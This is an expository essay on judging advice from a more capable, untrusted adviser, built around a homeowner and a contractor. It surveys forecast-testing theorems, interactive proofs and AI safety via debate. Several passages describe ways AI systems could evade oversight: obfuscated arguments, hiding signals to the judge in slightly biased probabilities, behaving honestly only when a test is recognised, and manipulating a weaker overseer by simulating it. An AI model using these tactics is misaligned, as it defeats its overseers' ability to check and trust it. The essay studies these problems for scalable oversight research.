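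In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) extended this far beyond calibration. He showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that never rejects correct forecasts, whatever the outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni proved a similar theorem for tests that may occasionally reject a true expert. If the test passes a true expert with probability 1 − ε, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 1 − ε as she likes. Collecting more data doesn't help, because Shmaya (2008) extended the result to tests that may use an infinitely long record.

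The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which picks the outcomes. If the forecaster knew the probabilities Nature was using, she could pass by announcing them, because the test rarely rejects the truth. She therefore has a good reply to every strategy Nature might use. A minimax theorem then implies that she has a single randomised strategy that does almost as well against each of them, so she doesn't need to know which one she faces.

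The theorem makes three assumptions, and the homeowner may be able to escape each of them.

The first is that the test is unlikely to reject a true expert, whatever the truth is. The tester can't rule out any pattern of outcomes in advance, including cracks that move entirely at random. Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester has prior beliefs about how the outcomes arise and accepts a small chance, by those beliefs, of failing a true expert. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their theorem doesn't extend to experts whose probabilities always stay at least a certain distance from 50%. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) proposes a test in which the expert has to name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An ignorant expert can't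 manipulate this test, but it works only for theories that someone can learn from data.

The second assumption is that the tester sees only the forecasts the expert makes as events unfold. If the expert had to say at the start what she would forecast after every possible run of outcomes, the tester could also use her forecasts for outcomes that never happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this kind that an ignorant expert can't reliably pass, though few contractors could supply such a complete theory.

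The third is that she knows which test you will use, or at least how likely you are to choose each one. No single strategy works against every test, so it helps somewhat not to tell her how you will judge her.

These results don't undermine the calculation about fifty correct recommendations. Those were definite claims about gutters and tiles, and a guesser would soon get one wrong. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that she must always be right, because that rule would reject a true expert if the outcomes were unpredictable. The homeowner can use such a rule because he already knows that a competent person can usually tell why a gutter leaks.

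### Comparing forecasters

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart say that testers should identify expertise by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), because anyone can achieve good calibration. Suppose one house in five is sinking, and that cracks move in 80% of sinking houses and 10% of sound ones, so 24% of cracks move overall. A contractor who says there is a 24% chance for every house is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.18. One who can recognise a sinking house and says 80% or 10% accordingly is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.10. The homeowner can't tell from a score of 0.18 alone whether the contractor is ignorant or cracks are just hard to predict, but he could compare it with a second contractor's score.

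Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a test that checks forecasters on each combination of their forecasts. If one forecaster keeps saying 40% when another says 30%, the outcome can't match both rates in those cases, so at least one of them must eventually fail. They prove that a true expert will pass whatever the others do. When a true expert is present, a false one will fail unless the true probabilities belong to a set that is small in a topological sense. A stricter version of the test makes it almost impossible for two false experts to both pass, even without a true expert present, but it also fails some true experts.

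*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed. The test needs no prior knowledge of the true probabilities and reaches any chosen precision within a fixed time.

Telling two contractors apart by their track records may take longer than the homeowner has. If one puts the chance that a crack will move at 40% and the other at 30%, and 40% of the cracks do move, it takes about 130 houses before the record favours the first by 20 to 1. If one says 90% and the other 10%, two houses with the same outcome can favour one of them by 81 to 1. He should ask them about cases on which they strongly disagree, and get their answers separately, since an ignorant contractor can match a good one by copying her.

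Comparing contractors reveals what they know, though, and the waiting contractor knows plenty. If both know all about cracks and are waiting for a large job, both will pass the comparison.

### When people follow the best records

A good record also attracts followers, which can make other people's records less useful. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community of scientists trying to work out how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her beliefs, some more accurately than others. Everyone can see how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. They then combine their own evidence with the opinions of those with the best records. Some listen only to the top 5%, and others to anyone in the top half.

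Huang compared simulated scientists who listen to the best performers with a version in which they rank one another but ignore one another's opinions. Averaged over 600 runs, the scientists who listened had less accurate beliefs, and recognition was a much less reliable sign of accuracy among them. Early on, some scientists had good records by luck, and their mistaken opinions spread. Everyone's opinions then became so similar that later predictions barely distinguished the good scientists from the bad.

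When the scientists waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone, they became much more accurate and much better at recognizing experts. Having half of them choose at random whom to listen to helped less, because that half sometimes listened to people who were usually wrong.

A contractor's early perfect record may be luck. Suppose a town has twenty contractors, each right 80% of the time. After five jobs each, six or seven of them will probably have perfect records. After fifty jobs each, the chance that any of them has one is about 1 in 3,500. A homeowner who asks around when they have done only a few jobs may find that everybody recommends the same lucky contractor.

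The simulation is about scientists and applies to laypeople only indirectly, because they often rely on whoever the experts respect. Its result also depends on how people learn. Huang discusses a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman in which people change whom they consult only gradually, and the community does learn to rely on its most accurate members.

### What makes a record informative

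A track record is useful evidence only if the receiver can check the outcomes and the outcomes depend on whether the advice was good. In the previous section's example, walls stayed still after the repair in 85% of sinking houses and 99% of sound ones. A contractor who repairs only sound houses is therefore about 4.6 times as likely as one who repairs only sinking houses to have ten customers whose walls all stayed still. An independent survey done before each repair would be much better evidence of whether the house was sinking.

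A track record is weaker evidence when the adviser chooses which cases to show. A contractor who has done 200 jobs and gets 80% of them right can give a homeowner the names of fifty satisfied customers and still have over a hundred left. The homeowner could ask for her last fifty jobs instead, or pick some from the building inspector's files. Even a complete list can mislead him if she takes on harder work than her competitors. Huang makes this point about top scientists, whose records may look worse because they attempt the hardest problems.

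A homeowner judging a contractor's advice on a foundation repair should look at advice she gave when the stakes were similar. He will probably need only one such repair in his life, but he can look at how she treated other people with cracked walls, or he can test her. Suppose a surveyor finds a house that is certainly sound but has an alarming crack, and its owner asks her for advice, posing as an ordinary customer with money to spend. An honest contractor of ordinary skill would advise against the repair 90% of the time. A contractor who has been waiting for a chance to cheat would recommend it, unless she realised it was a test.

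Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance that a contractor is dishonest, and tests her. If a dishonest contractor would recognise each test half the time, passing one lowers the homeowner's suspicion to 6%, and passing three lowers it to about 2%. If she would recognise every test, passing three raises it to 13%, because an honest contractor might have made a mistake in one of them. A more capable adviser is more likely to recognise a test, for example by noticing that the owner asked odd questions or that a surveyor had visited the week before.

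She may also know that people run tests but be unable to tell which jobs are tests. She might then advise real customers honestly too, in case they are testing her. This protects customers for as long as she believes any large job could be a test.

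## What a weaker questioner can establish by asking

In the second section, the homeowner learned nothing from his questions because the contractor had an answer ready for each one. Some questions do work on an adviser like that, and computer scientists have studied them since 1985 as *interactive proofs*. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a powerful but untrusted prover who tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. Here, the adviser is the prover and the receiver is the verifier.

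In an interactive proof, an adviser who follows the rules must be able to convince the receiver of any true claim (*completeness*). No adviser, even one who breaks the rules, may have more than a small chance of convincing him of a false claim (*soundness*).

### Twenty questions about two graphs

A graph here is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same shape if you can rename the dots of one and get the other. It can be hard to tell whether two graphs have the same shape, because you can match the dots of two 20-dot graphs in over two quintillion ways.

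Suppose the adviser claims that graphs A and B have different shapes. If they had the same shape, she could simply show the receiver how to match the dots, but nobody knows an equally short way to prove a difference. So he questions her instead:

1. He secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. He renames the dots of that graph at random and redraws it.
3. He shows her the drawing and asks which graph it came from.

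If the shapes differ, a sufficiently capable adviser can always tell which graph the drawing came from by comparing it with both. If the shapes are the same, the drawing is equally likely to have come from either graph, so she can only guess. Her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

A receiver who started out 30% sure of her claim should now put the odds at about 450,000 to 1 in its favour. The likelihood ratio is about a million even if he is certain that she wants to deceive him. In the first section, by contrast, an even chance that the contractor was a pure seller meant that her recommendation could at most double the odds, however skilled she was.

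Preparation doesn't help her either. She could write down a reply to every drawing he might show her, but if the graphs have the same shape, each drawing has two possible answers, and his coin flip determines which is right. The contractor could prepare for the homeowner's doubts because a good reply to a doubt such as "the house has stood for eighty years" depended only on the doubt itself.

The coin has to stay hidden in this protocol. If the adviser sees it, or notices that he always alternates between A and B, she will pass every round with a false claim. Other protocols work with coins tossed in the open. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that anything a receiver can establish with secret coins, he can also establish with public ones. What matters then is that he tosses them after the adviser has committed herself to her earlier answers. (The next section covers unpredictability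 as a general policy.)

The homeowner could use the same method if the contractor said his crack was a different kind from the harmless one next door. He could photograph short stretches of both cracks, pick photographs at random and ask her which house each came from. If she got 20 right in a row, there would have to be a difference she could see. She might only be recognizing the wallpaper, though, and a real difference between the cracks wouldn't necessarily mean that his house is sinking.

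*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) applies such protocols to AI agents. In six families of tasks, a false claim has less than one chance in eight million of passing.

### What one adviser can prove, and what two can

The theorem IP = PSPACE establishes how far this method can go. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that a receiver can settle by interrogating one adviser of unlimited ability, while his own work stays *polynomial*, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. The two sets are the same, so the receiver can settle any question in PSPACE, such as whether the first player wins a game of Go, with a limit on the number of moves, if both sides play perfectly.

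If a questioner can state his question as an exact computation, one sufficiently powerful adviser can prove the answer to him, even if her work would take longer than the age of the universe to repeat. He doesn't need a second opinion or any idea of her motive.

A few questions can test so much work because the proof of the theorem turns the computation into algebra, which spreads out a lie that might otherwise affect only one step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the adviser describes the wrong line and the receiver picks one of a million points at random, the height she gives for that point will be wrong at least 999,999 times in a million. The real protocol uses more complicated curves and a chain of such questions, each of which reduces the claim to a simpler one, until the receiver can check the last one himself.

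A weaker questioner can establish even more with two advisers than with one, provided the two can't communicate while being questioned. This is the theorem MIP = NEXP. NEXP includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long, far too long for the questioner to read. The advisers can share a motive and spend years agreeing on a story beforehand.

Questioning two advisers separately helps because a single liar can adapt each answer to the questions that came before. Say the questioner asks the first adviser ten questions and the second only one of the ten, chosen at random. If the first adapts one answer to the rest of her conversation, the second has a one in ten chance of contradicting her. If she did this in fifty such interviews, her chance of never being contradicted would be about 0.5%. The advisers' safest course is to stick to answers they fixed beforehand, which the questioner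 can then spot-check like a very long finished document.

In the third section, a second contractor added no information because he always agreed with the first. Questioning him separately and in enough detail could provide a lot, but only if the two can't communicate, which is hard to ensure because they can usually phone each other.

### When the steps are human judgments

Both theorems require the question to be fully specified as mathematics. Chen and colleagues point out that this rules out computations that consult an *oracle*, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see, such as human judgment or the web. Their example is a long legal contract. Whether the contract is sound depends on whether each passage is. Only a competent reader can judge that, and the reader's judgment can't be expressed as algebra.

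Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no interactive proof with one adviser can cover all questions whose answers depend on a set of judgments. If the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, the receiver has to check every one. But Chen and colleagues show that one adviser is enough if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share of the judgments were wrong.

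Suppose the contractor bases her conclusion on 1,000 readings, and it would still hold if up to 5% of them were wrong. If her conclusion is false, more than 50 readings must be wrong, and checking 60 at random will find at least one wrong reading about 95% of the time. If a single wrong reading could overturn the conclusion, the same 60 checks might have only a 6% chance of finding it.

For simple questions of this kind, the questioner may not need the adviser. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) ran such a protocol on 50 images, with the conclusion decided by majority vote over many partial views of each image. The receiver could have estimated the result by sampling about as many views himself, as the paper acknowledges. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers.

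The receiver can also make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who questions an AI system and may misjudge some of its answers. In one example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements of a schedule, such as that no speaker has to be in two rooms at once. He rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough have passed. Each extra check makes him less likely to accept a bad schedule, but it also gives him another chance to reject a good one by mistake.

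The table shows the results for a schedule with 100 requirements, if he never misses a real conflict but wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of his checks.

| Conflicts in a bad schedule | Random checks needed to catch it 95% of the time | Chance that a good schedule passes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 5% |
| 5 | 59 | 55% |
| 20 | 14 | 87% |

If there may be only one conflict, the questioner would do better to read all 100 requirements once. Random questions save him work only when a false claim has to be wrong in many places. Algebra guarantees this for mathematical claims, but nothing guarantees it for ordinary ones, so he needs another way to find the one bad step.

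### An opponent who finds the error

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second adviser. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. One wins only if the other loses. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the proposal as a way to get advice safely from highly capable AI systems.

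"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice and Bob debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Each gives the strongest reply available instead of listing everything that matters about either place. The debate therefore follows one path through all the possible arguments, and its result is evidence of which first answer was better, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence of which opening moves were good.

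A mathematical example shows how this can expose a lie. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers up to a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. She then has to split that half again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

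Irving and colleagues show that perfectly played debates can settle every question in PSPACE. A single adviser can already do that for purely mathematical questions. According to Chen and colleagues, adding a second adviser lets the result hold even when some steps are human judgments. If the second adviser can always point to the bad step, the judge has to assess only that one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge of a debate has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to a step that doesn't follow from its two inputs, which may be results of other steps or parts of the original question. In a computation of a billion steps, the judge needs 30 bits (yes-or-no facts) to find the step Bob means and three more to check it. For an input of a million bits, they give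 a figure of about 20 bits, which is roughly the least the judge could need if the answer depends on every bit of the input. By their formula, the judge needs about 43 bits if judging the debate directly would take a trillion steps.

These results assume debaters with unlimited ability. Debate also depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues add that the two sides need equal abilities and that one of them has to be truthful. The homeowner would need a surveyor who was as skilled as the contractor and wanted to prove the contractor wrong.

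### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that people who argued for false answers in trial debates often got around the method. They built long arguments so that even they didn't know where the fatal error was. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

One example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has prime factors. It is known to have them, although nobody has published them. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and gives a test that shows this, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of those two statements is false, but he can't tell which without information about the factors that he doesn't have. His opponent can likewise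 say that one step of his proof must be wrong but that she can't tell which.

If the debaters split the disputed statements further, every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step he checks in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest side could explain that checking a proof is much easier than finding factors. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they built obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

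A dishonest debater doesn't need much skill to use this strategy. She chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if her answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it's wrong. She then defends that claim the same way, and so on. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can use them to support almost anything.

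Suppose the contractor gives a forty-step argument that the house is sinking. The surveyor, who has seen five hundred cracked houses, is sure it isn't, but he can't say which step is wrong. If there is one bad step and the homeowner checks three at random, the homeowner has a 7.5% chance of finding it. The surveyor could try to give his own forty-step argument, but his confidence may come from all those houses and not from any chain of reasoning. Barnes and Christiano think this is common, and that experts are entitled to 90% confidence far more often than they can write down an argument a layman could check.

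Researchers had already found fixes for simpler tricks. When a debater used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited her, her opponent could question a copy of her saved at the moment she used the phrase. The copy wouldn't know which part of the argument was later disputed, so it was like a second adviser questioned separately. This works with an AI system but not with a human contractor, who can't be copied.

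### Three replies

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side can take exponentially many. The debaters, Alice and Bob, follow a procedure that everyone agreed on in advance. At each step that depends on human judgment, Alice states how likely the judgment is to be yes. She and Bob then pick yes or no with that probability, using a random number they generate jointly so that neither can control it. If Bob thinks her figure is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge tests that one step by sampling human judgments.

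This prevents obfuscation because Bob can carry out the procedure himself and will notice if Alice departs from it. It therefore applies only to questions that such a procedure can answer, and the surveyor's intuition can't supply one. The answer also must not change much when the judgments change slightly. Under the protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), the judge would take more than 19 million samples to settle the disputed step, even when the sensitivity parameter is 1. That is far more than a person could take, although the number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, and constants in proofs are often larger than necessary.

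*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice splits her claim into parts, and Bob says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to argue that one of his probabilities is too high or too low. In the RSA-2048 example, he could give both of her statements intermediate probabilities, and she couldn't show that either probability was wrong without knowing something about the factors, so she no longer benefits from not knowing where the error is.

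This works only if small errors in Bob's probabilities wouldn't change the conclusion. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, note two further weaknesses: the guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and the honest critic's winning strategy may depend in a complicated way on what the liar is doing.

Their own protocol covers the same class of questions without those weaknesses. Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds she cited, and has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a lie. After 16 picks, the chance he has missed every lie is at most about 1%.

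But suppose she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One wrong paper would reverse the result, so Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets him point out that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

If each paper's correctness depends on further claims, the debate continues down through the levels. If Bob has a one in four chance of moving toward a lie at each of five levels, he has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching one on each attempt. He would need about 4,700 attempts to be 99% sure of finding a lie, whereas checking everything with 99 branches at each level would take 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking for it.

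The drawback is that an honest adviser also loses if her only argument is fragile. An ordinary chain of reasoning is as fragile as an argument can be, because every step has to hold. Li and colleagues think you should be suspicious of any argument that would fail if one human judgment were wrong. That seems right for the contractor's forty steps, but some true conclusions can be supported only by fragile arguments.

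### When the judge is wrong in predictable places

All three replies assume that the final judgment is good, or at least defines the right answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that splitting up a vague question often leaves parts that experts still disagree on, although splitting it may still help if the parts are easier than the whole.

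The judge can handle random mistakes by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but systematic mistakes are harder to handle. The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong about a small share ε of questions, when no one knows which ones. It lets Bob overrule the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can then win only with an argument that holds no matter which answers within that limit are wrong.

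The difficulty is deciding which questions ε is a share of. Suppose a judge is wrong about one in a thousand of the questions people normally ask him. Skilled debaters might steer the debate until nearly every decisive question is one he gets wrong. A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose true answers nobody knows. One reply was that giving experts more time might produce better answers to compare against. Another was to raise ε until the method stopped being useful, then lower it a little.

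### What advice would have to look like

To use any of these results, the receiver needs a precisely stated claim and some step he can check reliably. "You should have the foundations repaired" is too imprecise because it depends on the state of the house, how long he plans to live there, what else he could do with the money and how much risk he can tolerate. Zhang and colleagues limit their model to statements with a definite truth value, and even "the house is sinking" doesn't qualify until somebody specifies how far and how fast.

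Often there is also no step that the questioner can check. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Much of what the contractor relies on is similarly hard to check, such as how the cellar wall sounded when she knocked, or what usually happened to the houses it reminds her of. A doctor who says that a patient "looks unwell" may be reporting something real that neither the patient nor a rival doctor can check afterwards.

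The homeowner can sometimes turn part of the contractor's advice into a claim he can have checked. He could ask whether the north corner has dropped more than a centimetre relative to the south corner since the last survey, and have someone measure it. The measurement would answer a smaller question than his original one, but the contractor couldn't explain it away, even if she had an answer for everything else.

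### A true claim and an unknown motive

Even a perfect proof doesn't show the receiver why the adviser gave it. If the two graphs have different shapes, an honest adviser will pass all 20 rounds, and so will one who hopes to cheat him later. The method works on dishonest advisers because it doesn't depend on their motives, so passing it can't be evidence that the adviser is honest.

The adviser can also pursue other aims while proving something true. Holland and colleagues study a debater who reports slightly biased probabilities that are still accurate enough to win. The direction of the bias can carry information about a question the judge never asked. Each round carries little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose a check for biases that persist from one round to the next, but it adds work for the judge and limits only the kind of signalling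 they studied.

An adviser has even more freedom in an ordinary conversation, since she can choose which true claims to prove and when. A roofer might prove to a homeowner that the house's foundations are sound so that the homeowner still has money to buy a new roof from her.

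## Choosing a policy when the adviser can predict your reactions

The homeowner can rarely get proof, so he has to act on a probability. How high it needs to be depends on what he stands to gain and lose. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is good, *G* what he gains by following good advice, and *L* what he loses by following bad advice, both compared with ignoring it. As with the chess engine in the first section, he should follow the advice when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

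*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose the repair costs £90,000 and prevents £100,000 of damage if the house is sinking. Then *G* is £10,000 and *L* is £90,000, so he should go ahead only if he is more than 90% sure it is sinking.

He can lower that threshold by limiting what he could lose. Suppose he pays £10,000 to have one corner strengthened first, and has his own surveyor inspect the trench before anyone fills it. If the house is sinking, he continues and still gains £10,000. If it isn't, he stops and has lost £10,000. The threshold is now 10 / (10 + 10), or 50%. In the second section, a gauge that moved over the winter left him 77% sure that the house was sinking, so he should refuse the whole repair but accept the first stage.

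The first stage helps only if it exposes bad advice. If the surveyor misses bad advice one time in five, the average loss from it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 90 = 26, and the threshold rises to 72%. If the contractor can make any trench look convincing, the threshold returns to 90%.

The formula also needs a probability that applies to the advice he is getting. Suppose 92% of the recommendations he felt 92% sure about turned out to be good. By the formula, he should accept the full repair the next time he feels that sure. But a contractor who can predict his reactions may know which sound houses would leave him 92% sure that the repair is needed. A hostile one would recommend it only for those houses, so all her recommendations would be bad.

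Suppose there is a chance *s* that his contractor is like this, and that such a contractor makes these recommendations as often as an ordinary one. The probability that the advice is good is then 0.92 × (1 − *s*). A 3% chance that she is hostile lowers it below 90%. With the loss capped at 10, he could accept a 45% chance.

### An opponent who can simulate you

The forum writer habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, models an extreme version of this problem. He calls one agent strictly more competent than another if it can cheaply predict everything the other will do, including how the other will react to being influenced. The stronger agent can then treat the weaker one like any other part of its surroundings. The contractor could imagine a hundred versions of the conversation beforehand, then have the one that ends with the homeowner's signature. (The first section's efficient adviser made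 no errors the receiver could predict. This one can also predict his errors.)

He calls this "diagonalizing" against the weaker agent, though he asks readers for a better word. The term alludes to Georg Cantor's proof that any list of the real numbers leaves some out, because you can construct a number that differs from every number on it. Similarly, if the homeowner prepares for a list of tricks, the contractor can predict the list and use a trick that isn't on it.

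If the adviser can predict the weaker agent perfectly, habryka thinks the agent's best policy is roughly to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the contractor only wants to harm the homeowner, the homeowner's safest policy is to do whatever he would have done if she had said nothing. No policy can guarantee him a better result, because she could always talk nonsense.

Real opponents have to do some work to predict you. habryka divides that work into three steps and, for each, gives a response that makes it harder.

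| What the opponent has to do | What makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Learn enough about you to build a model of you | Remove the opponent from your surroundings |
| Use the model to predict what you will do | Become unpredictable |
| Find something to show you that reliably produces the reaction they want | Restrict what you take in |

The homeowner could stop letting the contractor into the house, decide some things by rolling a die, or refuse to look at anything except a written estimate. habryka offered this model after a reader asked why there should be exactly three responses, and he admits in a footnote that he is using one list of three to justify another.

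He also names useful strategies that the model leaves out: building networks of trust, hiring independent auditors, running randomised experiments, and getting better at working out the truth for yourself. The model contains only you and the opponent, so no one can act as an auditor or ally. It also covers only how to limit harm, not how to do well after that. These omissions matter a great deal to the homeowner because, even if the contractor has studied him for years, she has had no chance to study a surveyor he picked from a directory this morning.

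### What the responses cost

Restricting the advice you hear means losing good advice along with the bad, so it can be better to keep listening but react less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies decisions based on data from people who know how the decision maker will use it. Suppose the homeowner spends more when the contractor's photographs look more alarming. The more the photographs influence him, the more effort contractors will put into taking alarming ones. Some contractors are better at this than others, so the photographs become a less reliable guide to the wall's condition.

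In a simple version of their model, contractors' skill at exaggerating varies as much as the true condition of the walls, and independently of it. If he takes the photographs at face value, his average squared error is as large as if he had ignored them. If he keeps adjusting the weight he gives them to what they deserve given how much contractors then exaggerate, he settles on a weight of about 0.68, and his error falls to 32% of that level. If he instead commits in advance to a weight of 0.59, it falls to 29%. Contractors exaggerate less in response to the lower weight, so the photographs now deserve a weight of 0.74. He will be tempted to trust them more, but contractors who expected that would exaggerate more again. In this example, most of the benefit comes from discounting the photographs at all, and committing to discount them further adds only a little.

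Removing hostile sources means losing honest ones too if you can't reliably tell them apart. Suppose one local contractor in ten is a seller, and the homeowner's test rejects 90% of sellers but also 20% of honest contractors. Two thirds of the contractors he rejects will be honest. Only about one in 73 of the remaining contractors will be a seller, but that seller will be one who can pass his test.

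Unpredictable decisions can be expensive too. If the homeowner is 30% sure that the house is sinking and tosses a coin to decide on the £90,000 repair, he loses £30,000 on average compared with refusing it. Being unpredictable about checking is much cheaper. Suppose a contractor earns £30,000 from a needless repair, but loses £70,000 in fines and later business if an independent survey exposes her. Cheating costs her money on average if the chance of a survey is above 30%. A customer who can't afford to check every job could tell her that he will roll a die and order a survey on a one or two. As with the secret random questions in the last section, she can know the policy without knowing the result. He should use a real die, since people who try to act randomly often follow patterns.

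### When free information can hurt

Restricting what you take in may seem irrational, because I. J. Good's theorem (mentioned in the second section) implies that free information can't lower the expected utility of someone who updates correctly. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, says that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and describes another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

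New information lets you choose the best action for each thing you might learn, instead of a single action for all possible situations. You can't expect to do worse with it, because you could always choose the same action whatever you learned.

Suppose the homeowner is 30% sure that the house is sinking and is considering the staged repair. Going ahead is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so he would refuse and get 0. Now someone gives him the gauge from the second section for free. If he goes ahead only when it moves, he gains 10 in 24% of cases (30% × 80%) and loses 10 in 7% (70% × 10%), for an average gain of 1.7. If he were considering the full repair, the gauge would neither help nor hurt him, because even if it moved he would be only 77% sure, which is too unsure to go ahead.

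This works only if he judges the likelihoods correctly. If he mistakes the second section's prepared contractor for an ordinary one, his probability will rise from 30% to just over 50%, enough for him to start the staged repair. That repair is really worth −4, so her free arguments will have cost him £4,000 on average. If he knows he would give such arguments too much weight, he may do better not to hear them. Learned helplessness is another policy for people in this position.

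The adviser may also behave differently because she knows he is listening. Suppose she pushes the gauge in half of all houses because she knows he acts on it. The gauge then shows movement in 90% of sinking houses and 55% of sound ones, so a moving gauge raises his estimate from 30% to only 41%. That isn't enough for the staged repair, so the gauge is no longer useful to him.

Someone who reads a tampered gauge but allows for the tampering is no worse off than he would be without a gauge. Advice can leave a careful listener worse off than no advice only if his listening changes something besides the message. For example, a contractor who knows that a client pays for a repair whenever he sees a crack might make a crack.

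*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a purer example. You can take a black box or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. The weather makes no difference to what is in the boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. Suppose you think the two predictions are equally likely, and you judge an action only by what it would cause. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you become confident that she expected it, so you take the black box. Judged beforehand, that box has only an even chance of containing $1, so looking is worth 50 cents.

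*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several conditions for Good's theorem, including that your actions don't affect how likely each state of the world is. It credits Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that gathering information can reduce welfare because of how other people respond. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele find that the theorem doesn't generalise to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a homeowner who can only say that an event's probability is between 10% and 50%.

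In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing the advice to look before you leap with a rule to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is then rational only when it is a way to do that. This test is useful for the homeowner because an honest gauge makes his decision depend on whether the house is sinking, while a conversation with a prepared contractor may make it depend mainly on what she wants.

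### Proving that some advice is safe

Cole Wyeth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed working out mathematically which kinds of advice you can safely take from an untrusted adviser who is slightly more capable than you. The aim is to find rules for consulting the adviser that can't leave you worse off on average by your own values.

One of his examples is a choice between $6 and a gamble. The gamble picks one of ten puzzles at random and pays $10 if its solution has a certain property, which half of all solutions have. The puzzles are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check. If the adviser gives you solutions to seven of them and all seven would pay, you should take the gamble, because it is worth $7 on average even if the other three pay nothing.

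If she gives you only five winning solutions, she may have solved the other five and hidden them because they lose. You can then be sure only of $5 from the gamble, so you may prefer the $6. But if you can show that the other five are too hard for her to solve, she can't have hidden their solutions selectively. About half of them should then pay, so the gamble is worth $7.50. Under Wyeth's approach, you assume the worst about facts the adviser could have worked out and concealed, but use ordinary odds for facts she couldn't have worked out.

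This handles some filtered evidence exactly, but it requires a limit on what the adviser can compute. Wyeth would also restrict what the adviser can send. By default, the receiver would ask her to prove a particular statement, and a computer would tell him only whether her proof was valid. She could still mislead him by deliberately failing, but she would have few other ways to influence him. In the full plan, an AI system would learn to imitate the receiver and adviser working together, then consult a slightly more capable adviser in the same way.

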